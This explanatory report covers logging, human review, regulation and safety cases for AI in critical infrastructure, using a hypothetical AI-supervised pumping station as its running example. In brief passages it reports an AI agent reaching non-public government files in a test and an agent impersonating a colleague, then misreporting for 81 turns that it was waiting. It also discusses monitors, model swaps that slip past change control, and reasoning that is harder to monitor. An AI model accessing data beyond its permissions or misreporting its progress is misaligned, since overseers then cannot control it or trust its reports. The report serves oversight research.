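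In March 2026, a member of Arizona's utility commission opened an inquiry into how electricity, gas and water companies use AI, including in forecasting, storm response and plant operations. Arizona Public Service, an electricity company, responded in April.

An inventory also goes out of date. If a company files twice a year and a system changes the day after a filing, the official description stays wrong for about six months. The company may not know of the change. Ampyx Cyber points to an incident on 18 June 2026, when an OpenAI agent in an internal test gained access to non-public files on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. OpenAI ran the model and the test, but by its own account it did not learn of the access until 11 August, about eight weeks later. A utility whose supplier runs the agent will usually see less of the agent's activity than the supplier does.

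In a Carnegie study published on 3 December 2026, Pendleton and colleagues argue that regulators and owners have limited time to deal with such gaps. They spent a year studying how AI and critical infrastructure affect each other, and applied best practices from the adoption of earlier technologies. They conclude that companies are adopting AI faster than they are learning to guard against its risks. As a precedent, they cite utilities, which began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since.

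The comparison is a reasonable warning, but it does not measure how well any owner oversees its AI today. The study's other point is more relevant to records: infrastructure increasingly needs AI, which itself needs electricity, water and telecommunications. If a pumping station's AI supervisor and its log both run in a distant data centre, a power or network failure could cut off the log just when operators need it. The owner should therefore keep a current copy at the station.

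### How much review deployed agents receive

Developers of AI agents in many industries say that they keep people closely involved. Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom worked on agents already in use, and interviewed 20 teams. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) summarises the main results:

- 68 per cent of the agents take at most 10 steps before a person has to intervene;
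- 74 per cent depend mainly on people to evaluate them;
- 70 per cent use an existing model with written instructions instead of retraining it.

The figures for agents in use are imprecise. If all 86 practitioners answered the question about steps, chance could shift the 68 per cent by about 10 points either way. The practitioners also described their own systems, and people who run an agent badly may be less willing to take part.

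A limit of 10 steps protects a plant less than it appears to. The AI supervisor at the pumping station could read the tank level, check both pumps, read the weather warning, calculate a target, send the command and read back the new value in seven steps, changing the physical process before a person had to intervene. For infrastructure, the useful number is how many changes an agent can make to the plant without approval, which the survey did not report.

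Human evaluation can consist of grading a sample of an agent's work once a month, so the 74 per cent figure does not mean that people approve the actions of three-quarters of the agents.

*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* suggests that developers restrict agents' autonomy because models are not yet reliable enough to work alone for long. If that is the main reason, human review may decline as models improve, even if no one has shown that removing it is safe. Google's operators stopped approving cooling changes for a related reason, the effort involved.

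Little research has examined how review works in daily practice. Dhanorkar and colleagues observe that most studies of human oversight either use artificial checking tasks or discuss the subject in general terms. Infrastructure owners could provide better evidence from the approval records they already keep.

### Warnings that agents leave unused in their logs

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reviews logs from 95 failed runs by six systems in which several AI agents worked together, and suggests what closer reading of logs might find. The runs came from public research collections and mostly involved answering hard questions, so they are better evidence about how agents fail than about infrastructure.

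The log contained evidence against the error before the failure in 72 per cent of the runs. In about 60 of those runs (88 per cent), no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31 per cent of all runs, but no response removed the error.

Someone else often had time to step in. The median error occurred 18 per cent of the way through a run, and the median gap between an error and its visible effect was 67 per cent of the run, or about 40 minutes in a one-hour run. Wang and colleagues judged that independent reviewers who read the unused evidence could have caught most of the errors. This supports giving the log to a reader other than the agents that wrote it.

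Counting steps would have been a poor way to decide which log entries to review. In one run, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Of the agent's 98 actions, only renaming the account and sending the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent. A reviewer who began with those two entries would have found the fault quickly.

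Some logs also contained answers that no agent had written. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model supplier's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software still produced a final answer. At a plant, similar software might repeat the last set point after the model stopped and log it as the AI's decision. Each entry should therefore show whether the model finished its response or the software supplied a substitute.

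These results have two important limits. A language model, Claude, classified the logs, though the researchers compared its classifications with human labels where they could. Every run in the sample had failed, so, as with accident reports, the 88 per cent does not measure how often warnings go unused in general.

### When the model changes but its name does not

The pumping station's log lists "AI supervisor, version 3.2" as the author of each change. Suppose the owner approved version 3.2 in September after testing it on 200 past storms. The supplier runs the underlying language model on its own servers. On 3 November, the supplier replaces that model with a newer one but keeps the product's name and version number.

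| | 2 November | 4 November |
|---|---|---|
| Author in the log | AI supervisor, version 3.2 | AI supervisor, version 3.2 |
| Model that chose the target | The one the owner tested | One the owner has never tested |
| Target proposed from the same inputs | 1.80 m | 1.65 m |
| Limits checked | Within | Within |

The second entry could be accurate and still mislead a reader who assumed that the owner had approved version 3.2. Rosenthal warned that a supplier could make such a change between two calls to a model. According to Ampyx Cyber, a supplier's update can change how a tool behaves without altering the baseline, the list of software and settings that grid companies keep for protected systems. The grid company's process for approving changes may then never start.

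The effect depends on how someone uses the record. An operator who has seen months of good proposals from the old model may approve the new model's proposals just as readily. A routine reviewer may notice lower targets in November and attribute them to the weather. An investigator may ask the supplier to rerun version 3.2, get a different answer from the one in the log, and wrongly suspect that someone altered the entry.

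The simplest remedy is to record the exact model identifier that the supplier returns with each response. But the owner has to trust the supplier to report it correctly, and the supplier might reuse an identifier for a different model, as it might a product name. An owner that holds the model's files can instead compute their fingerprint and log it. The assistant that Fu and Gabriel installed runs at power plants cut off from outside networks, so a supplier cannot change it remotely.

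An owner that depends on a remote model can test it with the same set of past cases every night. If an update changes the proposal in a share *p* of situations, the chance that at least one of *n* cases reveals it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If an update affects 2 per cent of situations, 50 test cases would have a 64 per cent chance of revealing it, and 150 would have a 95 per cent chance. These figures assume that the cases are a random sample and that the old model always gives the same answer to the same case. Language models often vary, so the owner would need to run each case several times and look for a shift in the answers. The set should also include plenty of storms, because tests from dry days would miss a change that appears only in heavy rain.

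The ordinary log can help too. If the checking software normally refuses 2 per cent of the supervisor's 2,016 weekly proposals, reviewers see about 40 refusals a week. If the new model doubled that rate, they would see about 81, far more than chance would explain. A week of unusual weather could have the same effect, so reviewers can tell from the count that something changed, but not what caused it.

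A new model is one of several changes that can make an earlier approval obsolete. Ampyx Cyber lists seven such changes, with the evidence to keep for each. The table applies five of them to the pumping station.

| Change | Possible effect at the station | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Different targets from the same inputs | Model identifier, date, test results, decision on whether to go back |
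| Permissions | An assistant that could only read set points can now write them | Permissions before and after, result of an access test |
| Connected data | The supervisor starts using readings from another station | Diagram of connections, list of permitted sources |
| Approval step | A proposal takes effect unless the operator refuses it within five minutes | Old and new settings, name of the person who agreed to the change |
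| Feature added by the supplier | The supervisor begins to schedule pump maintenance | Supplier's notice, risk review, a way to switch the feature off |

This list is advice from Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that sells services to the companies that would follow it. FERC's report contains no new requirement of this kind. But keeping the records is a small burden compared with the harm of not knowing, after a flood, which model was running.

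The owner's contract can require the supplier to give notice before any such change and let the owner keep the approved model until the owner has tested its replacement. However, an old model may lack security fixes, and the supplier will eventually withdraw it. If the supplier must make an urgent change, the owner can return the supervisor to giving advice only, or go back to the station's older level rules, until the new model has passed the same tests as the old one.

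## What laws, standards and official guidance require

A contract can give an owner access to records, but it gives regulators and the public no right to see them, and a small water company may lack the bargaining power to negotiate such a contract. Laws, standards and official guidance could fill these gaps. This section compares them on five points: whether anyone must log events, whether a person must be able to understand the log, how long the owner must keep it, whether anyone must review it, and whether the text is binding.

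### Voluntary guidance in the United States and allied countries

The most specific official advice on AI in operational technology comes from CISA and its eight partner agencies. They ask owners to inventory AI components and anything that relies on them, and to log and monitor the AI's inputs and outputs. The log should also record the AI under its own identity, separate from those of people and other machines. At the hypothetical pumping station, the AI supervisor's actions would therefore need to be logged under its own account rather than a shared control-room login.

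Where AI changes the control logic, CISA recommends adding points at which a person can intervene, based on safety thresholds, changes of state or readings from other sensors. For example, the station's software could ask for an operator's approval whenever two level sensors in the wet well disagree by more than 10 centimetres. CISA also advises owners to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It says language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT.

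The guidance is less certain about explanations. It suggests that operators request clear documentation of how an AI system reached its output, but describes the adequacy of current explanation tools for OT as an open question. The tests of reasoning traces support that doubt. Logged inputs and outputs don't depend on the model's explanation of its output, so owners can follow the advice to log them now.

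CISA also prefers designs that send data out of the plant network without giving the AI standing access back into it. This favours advisory systems, because an AI supervisor outside such a network could recommend a tank level but could not set it.

The guidance is voluntary and sets no retention period. It recommends regular audits and review meetings but does not specify how often to hold them.

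The US standards institute NIST is preparing another voluntary text, a critical-infrastructure profile of its framework for managing AI risks. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) set out the plan on 7 April 2026. The profile is to address infrastructure's need for explainability, fail-safe operation and deterministic behaviour (the same input always gives the same output). One of the note's examples is a diagnostic assistant that gives "traceable, auditable rationales" for its recommendations, based partly on an inventory of the AI components in the product.

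The note contains no rule on logging, retention or review. In April, NIST was still inviting infrastructure companies and their suppliers to join a group that would comment on the work. An owner therefore cannot yet use the profile as a checklist.

### Which infrastructure AI the EU law covers

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its logging and oversight duties apply only to AI systems it classes as high-risk. In infrastructure, these are systems used as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Whether the Act requires a log therefore depends on what counts as a safety component.

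*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* revised the EU's definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The supplier determines the intended purpose. According to the regulation's introductory text, systems meant solely for automation, convenience, efficiency or better performance have no safety function.

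The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples.

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions on load, grid stability or shutdown | Forecasting demand; warning the control centre of a likely outage |
| Water | Sensing pressure in the drinking-water network; predicting sewage overflow that affects drinking water | No example given |
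| Road traffic | Monitoring traffic and adjusting the lights | Analysing traffic flow without changing anything |
| Gas | No example given | Predicting pipeline maintenance |

The electricity examples are hard to apply. The Commission's list of systems that are not high-risk also includes one that detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check. A supplier could plausibly classify the same product as high-risk or not. The Commission also excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances. It accepts that a faulty forecast could affect grid stability, but considers the link to possible harm too indirect.

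These classifications may change. The page refers to draft guidelines, which the Commission published on 19 May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The new definition became law about two months later.

The result is uncertain for the pumping station. It drains rainwater, which is not obviously part of the "supply of water" unless an overflow could reach drinking water. The supplier might also say its AI supervisor is meant to improve pump performance, although a failure that floods houses would endanger property.

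The Commission excludes some systems from the high-risk category partly because separate safety systems keep working without the AI. An owner who installs such protection may therefore strengthen the supplier's case that the AI is not high-risk, which could remove the legal duty to keep a log. It would be unwise to keep a log only if the classification requires one.

A supplier may also conclude that a system in one of the listed uses poses no significant risk. The supplier must then document that assessment before selling the system, and national authorities can ask to see it.

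### Logs and oversight under the AI Act

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after sale, and monitor its operation.

The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must identify the people who verified each result. No such list exists for infrastructure, so one supplier might log every proposal, refusal and approval at the pumping station, while another might log only the commands and argue that these are the relevant events.

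Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not require log entries that people can read. A Modbus command stored as the five bytes `06 00 28 00 B4`, with a timestamp, could form part of a compliant log. Article 13 comes closer to requiring readability, because the supplier's instructions must explain, where relevant, how users can collect, store and interpret the logs. A register map could explain how to interpret the Modbus command.

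The stronger duty concerns the system's output. Under *Article 14*, the supplier must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice unexpected behaviour;
- interpret its output correctly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- disregard, override or reverse its output;
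- stop it in a safe state.

The station could meet the duty on interpretation with a template that shows the old and new tank levels. Halting the pumps in a storm would be unsafe, so the stop button should disconnect the AI supervisor and return control to the older water-level rules. Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard because training may not prevent the bias.

*Article 26* also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must monitor the system according to the supplier's instructions and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. The article does not set an interval for reading the log, so the amount of routine review depends heavily on those instructions.

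The user must keep the automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Suppliers have the same minimum, according to *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, a copy of the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Both duties cover only the logs that the organisation controls. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier may hold the reasoning trace while the owner holds the commands, so each could comply without having the full sequence of events.

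Six months is a short time to keep records that an investigation may need. The panel on the Iberian blackout worked for almost eleven months, and Anthropic found its January incident only after publishing its account of three other incidents at the end of July. Under a six-month rule, a company could lawfully have deleted the record of the January incident before anyone knew it mattered. Compact entries take up little storage, so cost is a poor reason to keep them only for the minimum period. It would be more sensible to keep the commands, approvals and model versions for several years, even if the owner deletes bulkier data sooner.

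The Act would give people harmed by a failure little direct access to these records. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI, but that right excludes AI used in critical infrastructure.

### The new dates and the exemption for older systems

The logging and oversight duties for infrastructure were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and the other uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The EU said it delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

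A further exemption covers systems already on the market, based on when the supplier sold the first unit of a given type and model in the EU. For example, a supplier that sells its AI supervisor to one town in November 2027 could sell copies to forty more towns in 2029 without meeting the new requirements, provided the design stayed the same.

A significant change to the design ends the exemption. If the supplier replaced the language model without telling the owner, as in the version 3.2 example, the change might be significant enough for the full duties to apply. But the owner would need a record of the model version to notice the change, and the Act does not require exempt systems to keep one.

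AI in machinery will be regulated separately. The Commission must add requirements to the EU's machinery law that reflect those in the AI Act, including the ones on logs, and the added requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

### Security logs and event recorders on the North American grid

Grid companies in the United States already have binding duties to keep records. FERC explains that compliance with the reliability standards it approves is mandatory and enforceable. The standards cover the high-voltage grid, so they do not apply to waterworks or most local electricity distribution.

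The core definition in North America's cyber-security rules for the power grid includes any device whose loss or misuse would harm the grid's reliable operation within 15 minutes. An AI system that opened circuit breakers would clearly be covered. One that planned the next day's power flows might not be, unless it shared a network with protected equipment.

The standard CIP-007-6 requires companies to log successful logins, failed attempts and detected malicious code on the more important protected systems. They must keep the logs for at least 90 days at their most important sites, where feasible. For systems in the highest impact class, they must also review a summary or sample of the logs at least every 15 days.

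This review duty is stricter than the EU's because it sets an interval. However, the logs are meant for detecting intruders. An AI agent could log in under its authorized account, send a disastrous command and leave nothing unusual in the security log. Sampling the log would not help the reviewer, because the standard does not require the log to include the agent's decisions.

A separate standard, CIP-010-4, covers changes to software and settings. Companies must keep a baseline for each protected system, authorise and document departures from it, and check high-impact systems for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days. The baseline lists items such as operating systems, installed programs and security patches, so a new language model on a supplier's server can fall outside the process.

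Grid companies must also keep records for reconstructing disturbances. Standard PRC-002 requires recorders at selected points to log when circuit breakers open or close and to capture electrical measurements. Their clocks must stay within 2 milliseconds of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), and companies must keep the data retrievable for 10 days. The 30-second clock error in the pumping-station example would be 15,000 times the 2-millisecond limit.

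The duty to make these recordings is binding and detailed, although people need software to read them.

### The repeat-back rule

One grid standard, COM-002-4, requires people to confirm operating instructions, which are commands from operating staff to change or preserve the state of equipment on the high-voltage grid. The standard partly addresses a recommendation from the task force on the 2003 blackout to tighten communication protocols.

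Suppose a grid controller calls a power plant and tells the operator to reduce Unit 2 to 300 megawatts. The operator repeats the instruction, though not necessarily word for word. If the repetition is correct, the controller confirms it. If the operator says 200 megawatts, the controller gives the instruction again. If the operator doesn't answer or doesn't understand, the controller must take another action, such as calling someone else.

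Staff must use English for spoken and written instructions unless the parties agree on another language. Only spoken instructions between two people must be repeated. The main grid companies must assess at least once a year how well their staff follow the protocol. Companies can use voice recordings as evidence of compliance and must keep them for at least 90 days.

The rule applies before an action is taken, when an error is easiest to correct. It is the clearest example of a duty to confirm that a person has received an infrastructure command correctly. But it is designed for exchanges between people. If an AI system proposes 300 megawatts when it should have proposed 400, the controller and the plant operator can repeat the wrong number accurately without noticing the error.

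If the AI sends its command straight to the plant's control software, there is no spoken instruction to repeat. Grid companies already send automatic generation control signals this way every few seconds. An owner could therefore replace a telephone call with software, and so remove a human check, without breaking the standard.

The pumping station's controller also repeats back its commands, but this shows only that they arrived intact. A human receiver can also object to a command, for example because Unit 2 is under repair. To preserve that benefit, an owner who automates a spoken instruction needs a person or an independent check that can reject a command that arrives intact but makes no sense.

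### Nuclear power and aviation

Under US nuclear rules, reactor licences have long carried a condition that only licensed operators may manipulate the controls. Anyone using other equipment that could affect the reactor's power has also needed the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls. Reactors have automatic control and shutdown systems, so the condition has not banned machine control. It has required an operator to know about certain changes before they happen, which a log read afterwards cannot ensure.

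The nuclear regulators of the United States, Britain and Canada set out shared principles for AI in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). They advise judging a system by its autonomy and the consequences of its failure. The paper creates no new legal requirements, and AI systems in nuclear plants must still meet existing ones.

Most of the EU AI Act's high-risk duties apply to aviation only indirectly, because the Commission must take them into account when it writes aviation rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published more detailed guidance in 2024, in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning. The paper covers AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them, and leaves more advanced automation for later.

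EASA treats explanations during operation separately from records for use afterwards. A pilot or controller needs a clear, timely explanation, while an investigator needs recorded data to explain how the system behaved. The same distinction would suit a control room. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on a formal proposal to turn its work on AI into detailed specifications.

### Functional-safety standards

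Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment working correctly, such as a switch that stops a pump before a tank overflows. IEC 61508 is the main international standard for electronic and programmable equipment of this kind. It is not a law, but regulators, customers and insurers may demand compliance.

IEC 61508 requires documentation that is accurate and easy for its users to understand. This requirement covers work such as hazard analyses, tests and modifications, but it does not call for a readable entry for every command. The documentation therefore gives a reviewer a clear account of how engineers made a safety system, which a log of the system's actions would not contain.

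The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, predates modern language models. It recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults in safety software at the highest three of its four safety levels. Engineers who use it anyway must justify the choice.

*Standardizing AI Risk Assessments for Critical Infrastructure*, an overview from the American National Standards Institute, describes a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. The report covers AI inside a safety function, AI that helps engineers design one, and ordinary safety functions that protect equipment under AI control. The pumping station's AI supervisor belongs in the last group if a separate switch prevents overflow. The safety claim can then rest mainly on the switch, and the owner doesn't have to show that the AI's reasons are true.

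A joint group that includes the committee behind IEC 61508 is developing a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to turn this groundwork into requirements. ANSI notes that no single standard yet covers all of AI risk assessment for operational technology. An owner therefore has to combine several standards, and a supplier's certificate for one of them may be little evidence of the quality of the supplier's logs.

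### What the Singapore Consensus recommends

The most direct guidance on readable records comes from experts rather than lawmakers. In a companion to the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, including auditability and legibility. An agent is auditable if authorised people can reconstruct and verify its decisions and actions, during a task and afterwards, and legible if people can understand those decisions and actions.

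Under this distinction, a signed log of Modbus codes could be auditable but not legible. A fluent explanation would be legible, but no one could audit it without a supporting record.

For auditability, the companion report recommends that developers log inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs, outcomes, and reasoning traces that include rejected plans. This goes further than the log format of Bindschaedler and colleagues, which leaves out reasoning.

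The organisations that use the agents should protect the logs from tampering and set alerts on them. When agents from several companies work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep the audit trail coherent. That would make someone responsible for the whole trail, from the weather forecast to the pump command, which the EU's rule on logs "under their control" does not do.

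Bengio and colleagues conclude that regulators and standards bodies are converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct a chain of decisions. This reasonably describes where policy is heading, but current law requires less. Article 12 requires automatic recording but does not mention tamper-evident logs or list details for infrastructure suppliers to record.

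The experts also place less emphasis than CISA on human approval. They think people cannot approve every action of an agent that performs long chains of them, and suggest relaxing approval as the agent demonstrates reliability. CISA advises limiting active control without a person in the loop. An owner could follow both by keeping approval for large or irreversible changes and relaxing it for small ones within fixed limits. The companion report includes no test of how much demonstrated reliability would be enough for a power grid or waterworks.

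The Consensus describes itself as a scientific agreement on research priorities, not a policy document. It has no legal force, although regulators may draw on it.

### Machine-to-machine control and natural language

None of these texts prohibits machine-to-machine control in general, and none requires AI systems to exchange commands in natural language. CISA's advice to limit unsupervised AI control comes closest to a ban, but it is voluntary. A general ban would be hard to reconcile with existing infrastructure, which depends on automatic control loops, grid signals and protection systems that act faster than people can read.

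COM-002-4 requires only people to use a human language. The EU's rule on interpreting output lets designers use numbers, charts, fixed fields or sentences. An owner who gives operators a readable display could therefore let an AI supervisor send coded commands without breaching any of these texts. A law requiring the AI itself to communicate in sentences would be new.

The table compares the main texts.

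| Text | Must anyone log events? | Must a person be able to understand the log? | Minimum retention | Must anyone review it? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's joint guidance | Asks for inputs, outputs and a separate AI identity | Encourages explanations; their adequacy for OT is an open question | None | Recommends regular audits, with no interval | No |
| NIST's planned profile, as of the concept note | No rule | Auditable reasons appear only as an example | None | No rule | No |
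| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, automatically | People must be able to interpret the output; instructions must explain the logs where relevant | 6 months | Users must monitor operation, with no interval for reading logs | Yes, from 2 December 2027 for infrastructure uses |
| CIP-007-6, grid security logs | Yes: logins, failed attempts, malicious code | No | 90 days at the most important sites | Yes, every 15 days for high-impact systems | Yes |
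| CIP-010-4, grid configuration changes | Yes: changes to the baseline | No explicit rule | 3 years for evidence of compliance | Yes, every 35 days for high-impact systems | Yes |
| PRC-002, grid event recording | Yes: breaker operations and electrical measurements | No | 10 days | Only when someone requests the data | Yes |
| COM-002-4, grid operating instructions | Evidence of compliance, such as voice recordings | The receiver must repeat a spoken instruction correctly | 90 days for voice recordings | Yearly assessment of staff practice | Yes, for people |
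| Nuclear regulators' joint paper | Principles only | Principles only | None | Principles only | No |
| EASA's concept paper | Asks for data that can explain behaviour afterwards | Asks for clear explanations for users | No fixed period | Asks for continued monitoring of safety | No |
| IEC 61508 | Requires safety documentation, not a log of every command | Yes, for the documentation | No fixed period | Requires a functional-safety assessment | Only where a law, regulator or contract demands it |
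| Singapore Consensus companion report | Recommends detailed logs, including reasoning | Yes, as a separate principle | None | Recommends alerts and human checkpoints | No |

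## Building an assurance case with log evidence, a worked example

An owner can keep every log that these laws require and still not know whether its AI is safe enough to use. Engineers in hazardous industries address that question with an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim to the evidence for it. They call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, describes safety cases as a primary way to manage risk in the control systems of essential services. It is hard to make a safety case for AI because the same input may not always produce the same output, which makes the AI's effects on a plant difficult to predict.

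### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

The modern safety case grew out of the official inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people on an oil platform. According to *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (Stroud, 2026), companies that run offshore platforms must now show that they have identified the major hazards and reduced the risks to people as far as is reasonably practicable.

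Stroud uses a car's annual inspection as an example. The claim is that the car is roadworthy, and the certificate is the evidence. The argument is the reasoning that connects the certificate to the claim, and it depends on the assumption that nothing important has broken since the inspection. Stroud's certificate records a pass, but also a nail in one tyre. Engineers call this kind of doubt a defeater, because it could defeat the argument even though the certificate is genuine.

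Log evidence also needs an argument linking it to the claim. Unless operators at the hypothetical pumping station read the AI's proposals before approving them, a complete set of approvals does not support the claim that people check those proposals.

### The York methods

Two methods from the University of York help engineers build safety cases for AI. One of them, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), provides a process and reusable argument patterns for a single machine-learning component. Its six stages run from defining the component's role and safety requirements, through data, training and testing, to installing it in the larger system. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a car's emergency braking system for pedestrians, and explains that the process produces 34 items of evidence. An infrastructure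 owner that rents a language model would struggle to produce some of these, because only the supplier knows how it trained the model.

The other method covers a complete autonomous system. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) divides the main claim into two parts, that the system is safe in the conditions it was designed for and that it remains safe outside them. If engineers had tested the pumping station's supervisor only in storms of up to 40 millimetres of rain an hour, they would also have to show what happens in a storm of 55. They might show, for example, that the station would return to its older water-level rules.

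The July 2026 edition of SACE revised the stage on testing the finished system. The method still covers only work done before a system enters service, so the owner must plan the review of operating logs separately. A station with one agent for forecasts and another for pumps also needs further analysis, because SACE leaves out the extra risks of several autonomous systems working together.

*Safety Cases* (2024) ranks sixteen safety arguments for newer kinds of AI by how practical they are, how much confidence they could give and how well they would work for very powerful systems. Those based on monitoring, reasoning written out in text and tests in artificial environments rank highest, but none receives full marks. The argument from written reasoning has since weakened for some models, such as GPT-6 Astra, which is harder to monitor than its predecessors.

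*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that testing alone cannot provide enough assurance for AI agents, because nobody can list every possible failure in advance. It also argues that no single layer of protection is enough. An assurance case for the pumping station should therefore not depend entirely on the supervisor's test results or on one check of its commands.

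### Cases written to confirm

The main criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want to conclude that the system is safe. A company that needs approval can collect supporting evidence and stop looking before it finds a problem. Britain's Nimrod military aircraft had a safety case when one of them caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that many people had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades, and that this assumption had undermined the work on the case.

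Supporters reply that the method should make authors look for doubts. Stroud describes Assurance 2.0, a version developed by John Rushby and Robin Bloomfield, in which reviewers attach doubts, called defeaters, to the case and the authors must answer them with further argument and evidence. It also measures how strongly each piece of evidence confirms a claim. Evidence is strong when it would be much less likely if the claim were false. For instance, a log without complaints is weak evidence of safety if operators rarely complain even when something is wrong.

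This reply is only partly convincing, because authors can also choose doubts that are easy to answer. People outside the project should therefore write some of the doubts. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) finds that people still review assurance cases mostly by hand, and proposes using language models to help, with a person still involved. An owner could have a model suggest doubts that the authors missed, but if only the model checked the case, the owner would need a safety case for that model too.

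### The case for the pumping station

Regulators can ask for evidence about the AI itself or about the wider system it belongs to. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for Britain's nuclear regulator, says it is very unlikely that anyone can build enough confidence in an AI component alone. It recommends justifying the wider system by showing at least one of three things: the system can tolerate the AI's failures, other parts of the system prevent harm, or the AI reduces a greater risk than it creates.

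The pumping station's case relies mostly on parts other than the AI to prevent harm. All the figures for the station are invented. The main claim is that mistakes by AI supervisor version 3.2 will cause the station to overflow less than once in 100 years on average. Four smaller claims support it.

| Claim | What the audit trail can show | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor stays within limits | Past commands, the result of each check, refusals | Tests with forbidden commands; simulations of permitted ones; proof that no other route to the controller exists |
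| Independent protection works without the AI | Dates and results of tests; past activations | Physical tests with the AI disconnected |
| Operators can intervene in time | Time from each alarm to the operator's action | Calculation of how fast the tank fills; drills in a simulator |
| Reviewers find faults | Which entries they read, how long they took, what they found | Known errors planted in the log; comparison with a second record |

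The audit trail supports all four claims but cannot establish any of them on its own. The case also needs evidence that nobody has altered or removed entries.

### Staying within limits

Fixed software refuses any target level outside the range of 1.20 to 3.00 metres. A year of logs can show that it refused every forbidden target the supervisor sent, but not how it would handle a command the supervisor has never sent. Engineers should therefore also test it with values just outside the range, wrong units and badly formed messages.

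The limits protect the station only if every permitted command is safe. Engineers could simulate each of the 181 permitted whole-centimetre levels in each of 200 past storms, which would take 36,200 runs. They would also need to simulate sequences of changes. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) warns that software may block individual unsafe actions without making the whole task safe. For example, a target of 3.00 metres might be harmless in dry weather but would leave little free space if the supervisor kept it as a storm arrived. A lower maximum during rain warnings would address this.

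Adelard points out that even a random number generator could stay within safe bounds, so the owner must also show that the supervisor is worth using, for example by comparing it with the older level rules in the same simulated storms.

### Protection that works without the AI

The station also has a float switch, a simple device that rises with the water. At 3.40 metres it starts both pumps at full power, whatever target the AI has set. Suppose the supervisor's mistakes raise the water to that level once a year. For overflows to happen less than once in 100 years, this protection must fail less than once in every 100 times it has to act.

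IEC 61508, the functional-safety standard, expresses such requirements as safety integrity levels (SILs). The table gives the levels for protection that has to act no more than once a year. Its last column shows how many independent demands without a failure would support each level's upper limit with 95 per cent confidence.

| Level | Permitted chance of failure per demand | Demands needed without failure |
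|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | At least 1 in 100, below 1 in 10 | 29 |
| SIL 2 | At least 1 in 1,000, below 1 in 100 | 299 |
| SIL 3 | At least 1 in 10,000, below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | At least 1 in 100,000, below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

If the protection system fails in a share *p* of demands, the chance that it works *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 299, this is just under 5 per cent, so a system that failed once in 100 demands, or more often, would rarely work 299 times in a row. If one failure occurred during the tests, engineers would need 473 demands in total to claim with the same confidence that the system fails less than once in 100 demands.

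At one real demand a year, collecting this evidence would take 299 years. Staff could lift the float 299 times in an afternoon, but those tests would not be independent. They would show that the switch worked that day but not whether it would work after months of grease and corrosion. A safety integrity level also includes requirements for design and maintenance, so a long run of successful tests is not enough to meet one.

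For simple hardware, engineers can instead combine its failure rate with the time between tests. If the switch breaks unnoticed at a rate of λ times a year and staff test it every *T* years, the average chance that it is broken when needed is about

λ × *T* / 2

With a failure rate of 0.02 a year and annual tests, the chance is 1 in 100, which only just misses the target. Testing every three months reduces it to 1 in 400. If staff skip an annual test, it rises to 1 in 50 over the two years. The audit trail shows whether the tests took place on time.

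The calculation covers only the switch, but the pumps, wiring and power supply must work too. Engineers must test independence separately by disconnecting the AI, raising the water level and checking that the pumps start. Past activations cannot replace this test if the AI was connected every time.

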